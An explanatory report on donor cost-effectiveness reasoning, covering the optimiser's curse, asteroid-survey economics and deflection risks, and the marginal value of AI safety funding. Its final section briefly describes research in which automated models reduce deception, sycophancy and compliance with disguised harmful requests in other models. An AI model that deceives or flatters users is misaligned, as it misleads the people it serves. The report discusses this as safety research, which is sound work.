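The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, agreed that rough estimates should move towards the average, but noted that a bell curve on a logarithmic scale doesn't quite fit health programmes, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost. There is also no agreed group of projects to average over. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. Karnofsky preferred to rely on intuition and say so, because any formula he could write down would leave out most of what he knew. He admitted that this could become an excuse for wishful thinking.

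### The optimiser's curse

A donor who compares many projects has a further reason to be suspicious of the best-looking one. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and their estimates are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, because the donor is selecting the project with the largest upward error. With ten such projects the highest estimate averages about 1.5, and with a thousand about 3.2. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

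The effect shrinks when some options really are better, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. According to their correction (2007), if the true values of three options are one standard deviation of error apart, the winning estimate is still too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 they first published. The donor then picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If the options are three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 and the donor picks correctly 98 per cent of the time.

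In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stressed that the problem is expecting too much from the chosen option rather than choosing the wrong one. That is right when all the estimates are equally reliable and the projects come from the same group. In that case, marking down moves every estimate the same fraction of the way towards the same average. Their order doesn't change, so the donor should fund the same project but expect less from it.

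When some estimates are less reliable than others, a donor can easily choose the wrong project. Suppose three well-studied projects are each worth 10, estimated with a standard error of 1, and three speculative ones are each worth 8, estimated with a standard error of 5. The highest estimate averages about 10.85 in the first group and about 12.2 in the second. A donor who always funds the project with the highest estimate will choose a speculative one, which is worth less, more often than not.

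Doing without numbers does not avoid the problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that informal judgements are uncertain too, and that donors still pick whatever seems best. In a discussion of the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member worried about comparisons between causes, because the value of AI safety research is much less certain than the short-term benefit of giving cash to poor people.

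Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommended Smith and Winkler's solution in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which is for a donor to adjust each estimate using a prior and rank the projects by the adjusted figures. If the prior is right, the top project's adjusted figure will be right on average, however many projects are compared. So the curse strengthens the case for marking estimates down, but it doesn't determine which prior to use.

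### Can a prior rule out work on existential risk?

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* accepts that rough estimates should be lowered, but argues that only an extreme prior would lower them enough to make existential risk a poor cause. It gives the example of an imaginary invention, the metawidget, which has an even chance of returning 1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning 100, and otherwise returns nothing. Someone then analyses it with a method that gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random.

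Suppose the analysis gives an answer of 100. That makes the large return four times as likely relative to the others, but the modest return still contributes over twelve times as much expected value. If the initial chance of the large return had been 1 in 100, then after the same analysis it would contribute eight times as much as the modest one. The two sides can therefore disagree about the project even if they agree about the quality of the evidence.

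The post then applies this to AI. In a conference talk, Anna Salamon had estimated that research on AI risk saved eight lives per dollar in expectation, compared with about one life per $1,000 for international aid. If her estimate is either right or completely worthless, aid is the better choice only if the chance that she is right is below roughly 1 in 10,000, even without counting future generations. But the research might instead do harm, or her estimate might be 10,000 times too high, and neither seems far-fetched for a calculation with so many guessed inputs.

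Shulman's "charity doomsday argument" is an objection to priors that practically rule out enormous benefits. If humanity is likely to have a long and flourishing future, then some past projects, such as tracking asteroids, were immensely valuable. Someone who is sure that no charity can be immensely valuable should therefore conclude that humanity has no such future, but the record of ordinary charities would be a very strange basis for that conclusion. The argument is a good reason not to rule out huge benefits in advance, but a donor can accept it and still doubt that a particular project would produce them.

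Another prior in the post makes huge benefits rare but possible. Under it, one project in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. If people can already identify aid charities in the top thousandth, they might use similar reasoning to identify the top thousandth of those. People overcome much longer odds when they recognise an acquaintance in a foreign country. This comparison is too generous, though, because people have a lifetime of practice at recognising faces and usually find out quickly about mistakes. Those who estimate the value of work on existential risk have had almost no such practice.

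Karnofsky objected to arguments of this kind because he thought rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which had produced it. The post replies that a few failures mean little if each project had only a 10 per cent chance of visible success. Five such projects would all fail 59 per cent of the time, but fifty would all fail only about 0.5 per cent of the time. This reply therefore depends on how many comparable projects there have been, and the post doesn't count them.

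It also warns against marking down the same estimate twice. Suppose an analyst has already reduced a raw estimate of 100 to 10 because excellent projects are rare. A reader who mistakes the 10 for a raw estimate and applies the same adjustment will end up with about 3.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Karnofsky, by then at Open Philanthropy, argued for "hits-based giving". Like a start-up investor, a funder may accept that most grants will fail if a few enormous successes make up for the rest. One of his examples was private funding for research on the contraceptive pill.

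Suppose a funder makes 50 grants of $1 million, each with a 5 per cent chance of doing 100 times as much good as the same money given to a safe charity. On average, the grants do five times as much good as the safe charity would, and there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

A funder can accept both this view and his 2011 argument, though they may seem to conflict. A few grants can do most of the good only if projects vary enormously in value, and the more projects vary, the less the funder has to mark down a high estimate. The funder still needs a realistic estimate of the odds, because if the chance of success were really 0.5 per cent, the grants would do only half as much good as the safe charity.

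After a while, the funder can check its estimates against the results. If each grant had a 5 per cent chance of success, fifty failures in a row would happen about 8 per cent of the time. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, they would happen about 78 per cent of the time. This check works because everyone can see whether a new contraceptive prevents pregnancy. When a project aims to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, the catastrophe's absence doesn't show whether the project helped.

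### The argument from weak feedback

This lack of feedback is a central objection in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Strong longtermism is the view that the best option is whatever makes the distant future go best. The post describes existential risk as important, but cautions against projects whose results nobody can observe and whose case rests on a tiny chance of a vast benefit, as Bostrom's argument from 10^52 future lives does.

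The author compares such decisions to picking shares. An investor may sincerely believe that Indian shares will do best next year, but most investors who act on such beliefs would do better to hold a broad mix. Similarly, choosing the project with the highest calculated value could do less good in practice than choosing ones with solid support and clear signs of success or failure. For example, the author thinks a donor might reasonably choose malaria prevention in Nigeria over a model treaty on space settlement, even if a calculation favours the treaty.

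The author concedes that an investor who properly allowed for the difficulty of beating the market would also hold a bit of everything, so the objection can fit inside Karnofsky's framework. When people get little feedback, their errors are probably larger and they have less chance to discover how large, so their estimates should be marked down more.

The comparison with the stock market has a weakness, which the author partly acknowledges. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can profit from it. Few people have a similar incentive to look for ways to help the distant future, because future people, like the victims of some other problems, can't pay for help.

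### A lower estimate is not zero

A donor who marks an estimate down from 100 to 10 should still prefer the project to a well-tested one worth 5, whereas a donor who refuses to consider speculative projects would choose the well-tested one whatever later evidence showed. If a second, independent study also gives 100, with the same tenfold error, the marked-down median rises from 10 to about 22. Karnofsky put more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, for much the same reason. The further studies do need to address the estimate's weak points, since five careful studies of a disease are little evidence of whether a particular charity can treat it.

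Karnofsky has also described cluster thinking, a way of limiting the influence of extreme claims without discarding them. A donor considers a decision from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against one another. In a passage reproduced in *The best cause will disappoint you*, he explains that a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another would get no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Either argument could still settle a close decision. But if the larger claim is true, the donor will give the cause far less than it deserves.

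### When is a test worth more than either?

Peter Hurford, who later co-founded Rethink Priorities, argued in 2013 that donors should be sceptical of unproven causes. After long discussions with critics, he revised his approach to emphasise exploring, which means that donors who are very uncertain should spend money on finding out more before committing to whatever currently looks best.

Suppose a donor will give $1 million a year for ten years. An established charity saves 200 lives per million dollars. A new project has a 30 per cent chance of saving 500 per million and otherwise saves nobody. Over ten years, the charity would save 2,000 people and the new project would save 1,500 on average. But if a year's trial shows whether the project works, the donor can fund it for one year and then fund whichever option is better, which would save 2,760 people on average. A donor who gave the project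 no weight would never run the trial, and one who took a wildly optimistic estimate literally might think the trial unnecessary.

The trial is useful only if it is accurate enough to change the donor's choice. If it is wrong a third of the time, the average falls to 2,070, barely better than ignoring the project. If it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the project saves an average of only 196 lives per million even after a good result, so the donor should choose the charity whatever the trial shows. The trial is also useless if its results come after the money has been spent or the catastrophe has happened.

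Anthony Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, worked out a way to value research on global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could severely harm or destroy civilisation. Many methods for valuing information put a price on each life saved, which he thought might be inappropriate for disasters on this scale. Barrett instead asked how much planners could spend on research before the whole effort, including the research, bought no more safety per dollar than acting at once:

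most worth paying for research = (cost of best option before research × risk reduction after research / risk reduction before research) − cost of best option after research

Suppose the best option costs $10 billion and is expected to cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by 2 in a million. If research would let planners find an option that costs the same and cuts it by 3 in a million, they should be willing to pay up to $5 billion for the research. If they paid the full $5 billion, they would get a reduction of 3 in a million for $15 billion, the same rate as 2 in a million for $10 billion.

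Barrett illustrated the method with a simple model of asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. Planners could track and deflect asteroids for $7.5 billion, or store a year's food for everyone on Earth for $1,800 billion. If they consider only impacts from space, tracking and deflection reduce the risk about 20 times as much per dollar as storing food does. Stored food would also help people survive a nuclear war, and when the model includes this benefit, storing food is about two and a half times as cost-effective as tracking and deflection. Perfect information would be worth up to $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second.

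These are upper limits, because no real study removes all uncertainty, and Barrett intended the models only as illustrations. The $400 million figure also looks doubtful, because in that case the model gives tracking a 99.9 per cent chance of being the better option, so research would almost never lead planners to switch. Barrett's formula can assign a value to research even when the best option stays the same, but in the usual theory, information that can't change a decision has no value. The $2 billion figure is easier to defend, since stockpiling has only an 80 per cent chance of being the better option once the model includes nuclear war.

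## What has asteroid defence achieved, and what is left for extra money to do?

Barrett's asteroid figures were only illustrations, but asteroid defence also has a track record we can check. Governments have paid astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids since the 1990s. The search has gone so well that a new donor now faces a very different problem than the first funders did.

### From a joke to a government programme

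In 1960, geologists were still arguing about whether an impact or volcanic steam had made Meteor Crater in Arizona. Eugene Shoemaker and two colleagues largely settled the matter that year by reporting that they had found a type of quartz there that needs enormous pressure to form. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues found that clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. In 1991, geologists identified a buried crater of the right age at Chicxulub in Mexico.

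Astronomers who wanted money for a search still complained of a "giggle factor". In 1992 a NASA working group proposed an international survey called Spaceguard, a name from a science fiction novel by Arthur C. Clarke, which probably made the proposal harder to take seriously. Two years later, astronomers around the world had their telescopes trained on Jupiter when pieces of a comet hit it and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across within ten years. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by the end of 2020, a target it missed by a long way.

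This story is a fair but limited warning against dismissing ideas that sound silly. Suppose that one strange alarm in 100 is true, and that people laugh at 90 per cent of the false ones and 50 per cent of the true ones. Hearing laughter should then lower the chance that an alarm is true from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A physical finding that is 100 times as likely if the alarm is true would raise that chance to 36 per cent. The laughter matters little by comparison. A series of findings, such as the iridium and the crater, changed minds about asteroids. Most ideas that people laugh at never get findings like those, and we hear much less about them afterwards.

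The people who laughed at asteroid defence were partly right. Large impacts do happen, but the chance of one in any given century turned out to be small.

### How a survey reduces the risk

A survey doesn't move any asteroids. Astronomers photograph the same patch of sky several times, pick out the dots that have moved, and follow each one for long enough to compute its orbit. They can then project the orbit forward, usually for about a century. Nearly always the asteroid will miss, and from then on it adds almost nothing to the estimate of this century's risk. What remains is the risk from asteroids that nobody has found:

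remaining risk = risk in an average century × share not yet found

The philosopher Toby Ord gives these figures in his book *The Precipice* (2020):

| Diameter | Estimated number | Share found | Chance of impact in an average century | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km or more | about 4 | over 99% | 1 in 1.5 million | under 1 in 150 million |
| 1 to 10 km | about 920 | about 95% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |

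The catalogue is much less complete for smaller asteroids. According to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, there are about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres across, each large enough to devastate a region, and astronomers have found fewer than half of them. Smaller asteroids also hit more often. Joel Tan, who evaluates causes for donors, estimated the average rate for asteroids between 300 metres and 1.5 km across at 0.004 per cent a year, or about a 1 in 250 chance per century.

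Shulman called the problem "mostly solved". The commenter who disagreed with him pointed out that tracking asteroids does not change the long-run rate at which they hit the Earth. A collision or a close pass could also put a catalogued asteroid on a new course, and comets are harder to track than asteroids. These points are all true, but a donor wants to know about the next century or so, and another participant replied that the objection depends on how often such changes of course happen. The same participant took "mostly solved" to mean that extra money would do more good on other existential risks.

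### Newberry's estimate for past surveys

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, asked what it would have been worth to learn the surveys' results before anyone knew them. This matters because the surveys found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth, so in hindsight they saved nobody. Their value lay in the chance that they would find one. The formula is:

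cost per life saved = cost of surveys / (P × D × A)

P is the chance of an impact within a century, D is the expected number of deaths, and A is the chance that early detection would avert them.

Newberry ran the calculation twice, because people disagree about what an impact would do. The first covers asteroids of 1 to 10 km, which Newberry assumed would kill many people without threatening extinction. NASA had estimated in 1992 that such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population, which Newberry took as 1.9 billion people. The second covers asteroids of 10 km or more, which Newberry assumed would have at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. It counts everyone who would otherwise have lived, about 10^14 people if humanity never leaves the Earth.

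| | Catastrophe (1 to 10 km) | Possible extinction (10 km or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of surveys | $600 million | $600 million |
| P | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| D | 1.9 billion lives | 1 trillion lives |
| A | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Cost per life saved | $31,600 | $18,000 |

Newberry treated the first result as a robust lower bound on cost-effectiveness, since an impact of that size would undoubtedly be devastating. The second was a tentative upper bound, because even a 10 km asteroid might not end humanity. People live in varied places, and technology might help some of them survive. The second result also depends heavily on how many future lives are assumed. With Newberry's figure of 10^27 future lives if humanity spread through the Solar System, each dollar would save about 500 million lives.

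The value of A was a placeholder. Newberry wrote that the evidence for a precise figure was poor, since nobody had ever averted an impact, and that discussing deflection in detail could be risky. If A were 50 per cent, the catastrophe figure would fall to about $3,200 per life, close to the $3,500 that Newberry gave for the most effective traditional charities. At 5 per cent, past surveys cost about nine times as much per life as those charities, but they were still excellent value by the standards of governments, which often value a life at around $9 million.

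### What would more searching buy?

Newberry then estimated the cost of removing nearly all the remaining risk. Past surveys had reduced the chance of an impact by a 1 to 10 km asteroid to about 1 in 120,000, which corresponds to roughly 16,000 expected deaths over the century. If another $1.2 billion could bring that close to zero, each life saved would cost about $75,000. For asteroids of 10 km or more, Newberry's figure was just under $1,800 per life, apparently much better value than the surveys already done.

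These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, however. They leave out A, so they assume that finding an asteroid is enough to stop it. The second also leaves out the 1 per cent chance that the impact causes extinction, and treats extinction as certain. Putting the missing factors back changes the picture a great deal:

| | Past surveys | Further surveys, as published | Further surveys, same factors as past ones |
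|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | $31,600 | $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| Possible extinction | $18,000 | $1,800 | $3.6 million |

On Newberry's assumptions, the next life saved from a catastrophe costs about 48 times as much as the earlier ones, because the remaining risk is 24 times smaller and the work costs twice as much. Cost-effectiveness falls far more steeply than it would under logarithmic returns, since a list of large asteroids can be finished. A government that values a life at $9 million should still pay for the work, but a donor who can save a life elsewhere for $3,500 should not fund it on this basis alone.

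An older estimate has changed in the same way. In 2007 Jason Matheny, whose work Newberry was updating, imagined a $20 billion programme that would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century. He put that chance at one in a million and assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with 10 billion people alive at a time. The programme would then save 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each. With Ord's figure of 1 in 150 million, it would cost at least $375 per year of life. That is still cheap, but only if one counts the lives of people more than a million years into the future.

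Comets are the other gap. Newberry put the risk of a catastrophic comet impact at about 1 in 120,000 per century, the same as for the remaining large asteroids. Comets spend most of their time far from the Sun, where they are very hard to see, so a comparable survey would probably cost much more and, without a major advance in detection, should be less cost-effective than an asteroid survey. A NASA team reached a similar view in 2003, estimating that comets made up only about 1 per cent of the total risk.

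### Tan's estimate for lobbying

In 2022 Tan looked instead at spending money to lobby the United States government to keep a rocket ready to destroy or deflect an asteroid found at the last minute. He didn't consider paying for new telescopes, because he expected the ones already planned to find nearly every asteroid over 140 metres across before a new one could be built.

Tan gave lobbying a 54 per cent chance of success, an existing warning network a 59 per cent chance of spotting the asteroid, and the rocket a 98 per cent chance of dealing with it. He multiplied these to estimate that the plan would remove a little under a third of the remaining risk. The lobbying would cost about $21.7 million. He counted the rocket as only $593,000, because he thought government money would otherwise do far less good than a donor's. He estimated that the plan would provide 1,352 years of healthy life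 per $100,000, about twice as much as a GiveWell top charity.

This surprised Tan, who had expected a very low figure. He had done only a week of desk research and said he had low confidence in the findings and that they were very sensitive to the costs. He also told a reader that quick estimates like this tend to be too optimistic. His organisation therefore looked further into a cause only if it was estimated to be at least ten times as good as a GiveWell top charity, and asteroid lobbying fell below that threshold.

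Two of the inputs look too generous. The 98 per cent figure is based mostly on the success rates of crewed NASA missions and SpaceX launches. A good launch record is weak evidence about whether a rocket could stop an asteroid with weeks of warning.

The other problem is that Tan assumed astronomers had found about 40 per cent of the dangerous asteroids of every size, which was the share for asteroids over 140 metres. But asteroids over 1.5 km account for nearly 90 per cent of expected deaths in his own figures, and astronomers have found about 95 per cent of those. Using 95 per cent for the larger asteroids and changing nothing else cuts his estimate to about a fifth of its original value, which would make asteroid defence less than half as cost-effective as a GiveWell top charity.

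### Can anyone move an asteroid?

Making an asteroid cross the Earth's path a few minutes early or late is enough to prevent an impact, because the Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes. A push made years in advance can be tiny. After ten years, an asteroid that gained 2 centimetres per second will be about 6,300 km from where it would have been, which is roughly the Earth's radius. The true displacement is usually larger, because changing an asteroid's speed also changes how long each orbit takes. With one year's warning, the push would have to be about ten times stronger.

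NASA tested asteroid deflection on 26 September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither was a threat, but the pair made a convenient target because telescopes on Earth could time Dimorphos's orbit before and after the collision. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that the collision shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes.

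That was far more than scientists had predicted. The impact threw a great deal of rock backwards, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos harder than the spacecraft did. Even so, Dimorphos's speed changed by only about 2.7 millimetres per second. Over ten years, that change would shift an asteroid by about 850 km, or perhaps three times as much once the change in its orbit is included, so one DART might not be enough to save the Earth from an asteroid the size of Dimorphos. An asteroid 1 km across would have about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos. DART therefore showed that the method works, but not that anyone could yet stop the asteroids in Newberry's calculation.

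The recoil also depends on what the asteroid is made of. The European Space Agency launched a follow-up mission, Hera, in October 2024 to find out more, and presented its first results on 25 November 2026. Scientists had debated whether DART had left a crater, reshaped the asteroid or done neither. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that one face of Dimorphos is now a flattened crater the size of a sports stadium, while the rest looks much as it did. Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders a few metres wide are orbiting the pair.

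Hera still has to measure Dimorphos's mass so that researchers can calculate how much momentum the collision transferred. ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) says that Hera will release two small satellites in January 2027, one of them carrying a radar to look inside the asteroid. The European Space Agency is also planning a mission to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass safely about 32,000 km above the Earth in April 2029. Most donors could not afford to fund missions like these. Germany contributed about €130 million to Hera alone, or 37 per cent of the total.

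### Could someone use deflection as a weapon?

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox raised this worry in a 1964 book, and the astronomer Carl Sagan made it widely known in the 1990s. He and Steven Ostro argued that building deflection systems too early could create a greater danger than the asteroids themselves.

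The argument is stronger now that the natural risk is known to be so low. If the chance of an impact by a 1 to 10 km asteroid this century is 1 in 120,000, even a perfect defence can reduce the risk by at most that much. A 1 in 100,000 chance that someone used the same system to cause such an impact would outweigh the whole benefit. It is hard to be confident that the chance of misuse over a hundred years is lower than that.

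*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay from Founders Pledge, argues that the danger of asteroid deflection being used as a weapon is overstated. (SSSB stands for small solar system body.) A defender only has to make the asteroid miss Earth, whereas an attacker has to hit it, and probably a particular country. The asteroid would take months or years to arrive, giving the other side time to deflect it again and the political dispute time to change. Any state able to do this could make nuclear or biological weapons more cheaply. The essay cites researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who thought a patient attacker could routinely find asteroids with the force of nuclear weapons but would need months at best to use one.

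The essay admits that its claim about military usefulness is probably its weakest point, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons of doubtful military value, and that the danger may grow if people settle other parts of the Solar System. Its author would still rather fund general arms control than efforts aimed at this one weapon.

The targeting argument seems sound for now. DART-sized pushes can't aim a large asteroid at anything, and a good catalogue would make a changed orbit easier to notice. But much of this reassurance depends on present technology being weak, and wouldn't apply to a system strong enough to stop a 1 km asteroid. Since a survey will probably give decades of warning for an asteroid that large, governments can reasonably wait until they find one before building such a system. Waiting is riskier with comets, which may give only months of warning.

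### The asteroids nobody has found

Astronomers don't always get decades of warning about smaller asteroids either. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile picked up an asteroid, later named 2024 YR4, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. Astronomers soon calculated that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. In February 2025 NASA put the chance as high as 3.1 per cent, and within about a week it had fallen almost to zero.

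This rise and fall is normal. Suppose early observations show only that an asteroid will be somewhere along a strip a million kilometres long on the day in question, and the Earth takes up 12,700 km of the strip. The chance of a hit is about 1.3 per cent. If better observations halve the strip and the Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles. It keeps rising until the strip no longer includes the Earth, and then it drops to zero. People who don't know this can easily take a rising figure as a sign that things are getting worse.

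The case also exposed two weaknesses in the search. The asteroid had come from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can hardly see. From its brightness alone, astronomers could narrow its width only to between 40 and 90 metres, because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. An asteroid at the top of that range would have about eleven times the mass of one at the bottom. Astronomers later measured its heat with the James Webb Space Telescope and estimated that it was about 60 metres wide.

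NASA's next asteroid telescope, NEO Surveyor, should help with both. It will detect asteroids by the heat they give off, which makes their size easier to estimate and lets it find very dark ones. Some of the asteroids it will look for lie towards the Sun (NASA, 2026). NASA plans to launch it in September 2027 and run it for at least five years. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is already finding asteroids from the ground. In about ten hours of early observations, announced in June 2025, it found 2,104 new asteroids, including seven near-Earth ones.

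Some people want to look for much smaller asteroids. Reitsema (2017), in *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report on the Threat*, made the case for the B612 Foundation's research institute. He estimated there are over a million near-Earth asteroids at least 30 metres across, and objected to judging surveys only by the average number of lives they save per dollar, because an impact on a populated area could cause a public reaction that the average leaves out. His objection is reasonable for governments, which have to deal with that reaction. For a donor comparing causes, a disaster's wider effects belong in the estimate too, but they would have to be very large to make up for how rarely a small asteroid hits a city.

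### Who is paying, and what could a donor add?

Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, calculated in 2019 that NASA's planetary defence budget had grown more than fortyfold in ten years. By 2022 it was about 0.7 per cent of NASA's total budget, or roughly $170 million a year. A donor with a million dollars would have added well under 1 per cent to what NASA alone was spending.

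That money is less secure than it was. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in April to cut NASA's budget by 23 per cent, to $18.8 billion, and its science budget by 46 per cent. Congress had rejected a very similar request the year before. Mathewson's *Deja vu* (2026) lists NEO Surveyor among the projects that large cuts could delay or cancel. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee recommended $24.9 billion for NASA on 12 November 2026, slightly more than the $24.4 billion NASA received for 2026.

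Protecting a telescope that is nearly finished could be a better use of a donor's money than designing another one. Suppose a $1 million campaign had a 10 per cent chance of preventing a one-year delay to NEO Surveyor. If the delay led to 91 avoidable deaths, the whole average toll for a year, the campaign would save about nine lives on average, at $110,000 each. The real cost per life would be higher, because the telescope won't find every asteroid and finding one doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. The cost would be lower if the campaign saved the telescope from cancellation, which could leave the gap open for a decade or more.

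## If making advanced AI safe is very hard, is work on it worth less?

Wiblin ended his 2015 defence of AI safety research with four possibilities that he thought were all open. The fears might rest on a misunderstanding, so that there is no problem to solve. The problem might be real but fairly easy to solve in the time available. The outcome might be close and depend on how hard people work and when they start. Or the problem might be almost impossible to solve, in which case humanity would need to be extremely lucky.

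Extra work achieves little in the first two cases, where things go well without it, or in the last, where they go badly anyway. Nearly all of its value comes from the close call. So a donor who becomes more pessimistic may have reason to give more. If they used to think the problem easy and now think it a close call, they should raise their estimate of what extra work is worth, and lower it again only if they come to think the problem nearly impossible.

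The AI developer Anthropic made a similar division in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In the optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely good enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate ones, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic called a wide range of scenarios plausible and expected research to matter most in the intermediate ones. It also warned that the pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

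By 2026 Anthropic was paying more attention to who would do the research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AI models can speed up work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as much as they already speed up the development of their successors.

### A threshold with a deadline

In Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, somebody will eventually solve the problem, so extra work only brings the solution forward. He noted an exception, breaking a cipher to read a single message. If the message orders an attack at dawn, reading it after the attack is no use. AI safety may be similar, because other people decide when to build a dangerous system, and a method for making it safe has to be ready by then.

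Adapting the model takes one more quantity. Let Z be the total that everyone else will have spent on the problem when the danger arrives. If the problem costs less than Z to solve, others will solve it without the donor. If it costs much more, the donor's money won't be enough. An extra unit changes the outcome only if the cost lies just above Z. As before, z is the total spent so far, y is the highest plausible cost, p is the probability that the cost is no higher than y, and the possible costs spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The strip just above Z has a width of about 1/Z on that scale, so:

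chance that an extra unit decides the outcome = p / (Z × ln(y/z))

This holds when Z is between z and y. If Z is above y, the chance is zero, because others will already have covered every cost that anyone thought plausible.

In an invented example, the world has spent $1 billion on AI safety and will have spent $10 billion by the time the danger arrives. There is an even chance that solving the problem would cost no more than $1,000 billion. An extra $10 million then has about a 0.007 per cent chance, or 1 in 14,000, of deciding whether the problem is solved in time. Without that money, others have a 17 per cent chance of solving it in time. The table varies only the beliefs about cost.

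| Belief about the cost of a solution | Chance that others solve it in time | Chance that an extra $10 million decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly under $10 billion | 100% | 0 |
| Even chance that it is under $20 billion | 38% | 0.017% |
| Even chance that it is under $1,000 billion | 17% | 0.007% |
| Even chance that it is under $1 million billion | 8% | 0.004% |
| 5% chance that it is under $1,000 billion | 2% | 0.0007% |
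| Certainly over $100 billion | 0 | 0 |

Between the second row and the fourth, the highest plausible cost rises 50,000-fold, but the value of the extra money falls less than fivefold. As in the model without a deadline, the mere possibility that the problem is enormously hard is a weak reason to donate to something else.

The date the danger arrives matters more than the upper limit. If others had spent only $2 billion by then, the chance in the main example would be 0.036 per cent, and if they had spent $50 billion, it would be 0.0014 per cent. A donor who thinks that $2 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion are equally likely should use the average of the three chances, about 0.015 per cent. Four-fifths of that average comes from the $2 billion case, in which the danger arrives earliest.

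The formula includes only the limit on money. Some research takes years whatever the budget, so an early deadline could leave no time for a solution that would have been affordable. The formula also treats safety as a single threshold. If safety depends on many conditions holding at once, Yudkowsky's logistic curve is a better guide, and a very low starting chance of success then reduces the value of the work much more.

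### How much work is already going in?

Wiblin's 2015 figures implied a field of about 25 people. For a single August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner recruited 28 outside researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the faults studied. The field is now clearly many times larger than Wiblin assumed.

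A newcomer's chance of making a difference may not have shrunk quite in proportion. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. If that is true across the field, a capable new researcher can still find something valuable to do, though a donor may struggle to increase the number of such researchers.

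It is also unclear which work should count towards Z. Companies train their models on people's ratings of the answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the models better behaved and easier to sell, and Anthropic noted in 2023 that people in the field often disputed whether it "really" was safety research. Z is large if it includes everything companies spend on getting their models to follow instructions, but it could be far smaller if it includes only work that would help with systems more capable than people. If two estimates of Z differ tenfold, the resulting estimates of the value of extra money also differ tenfold, which is more than the whole disagreement over y in the table.

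Headcounts are becoming a poor measure. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while each automated researcher cost about $4.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The automated researchers were copies of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Chen and colleagues gave them ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in other models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five copies read the literature, proposed ways of retraining a small model, and had about half an hour on one processor to try each idea. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Claude never saw the test questions and was not allowed to train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

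Claude made progress on all ten. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The methods also helped on a test Claude didn't know about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Claude worked against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

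Claude's advantage over human researchers is less impressive than it first looks. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20 per cent for six human researchers' proposals. But the humans had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude's figure for each run is the best of roughly 150 attempts. According to Anthropic, Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

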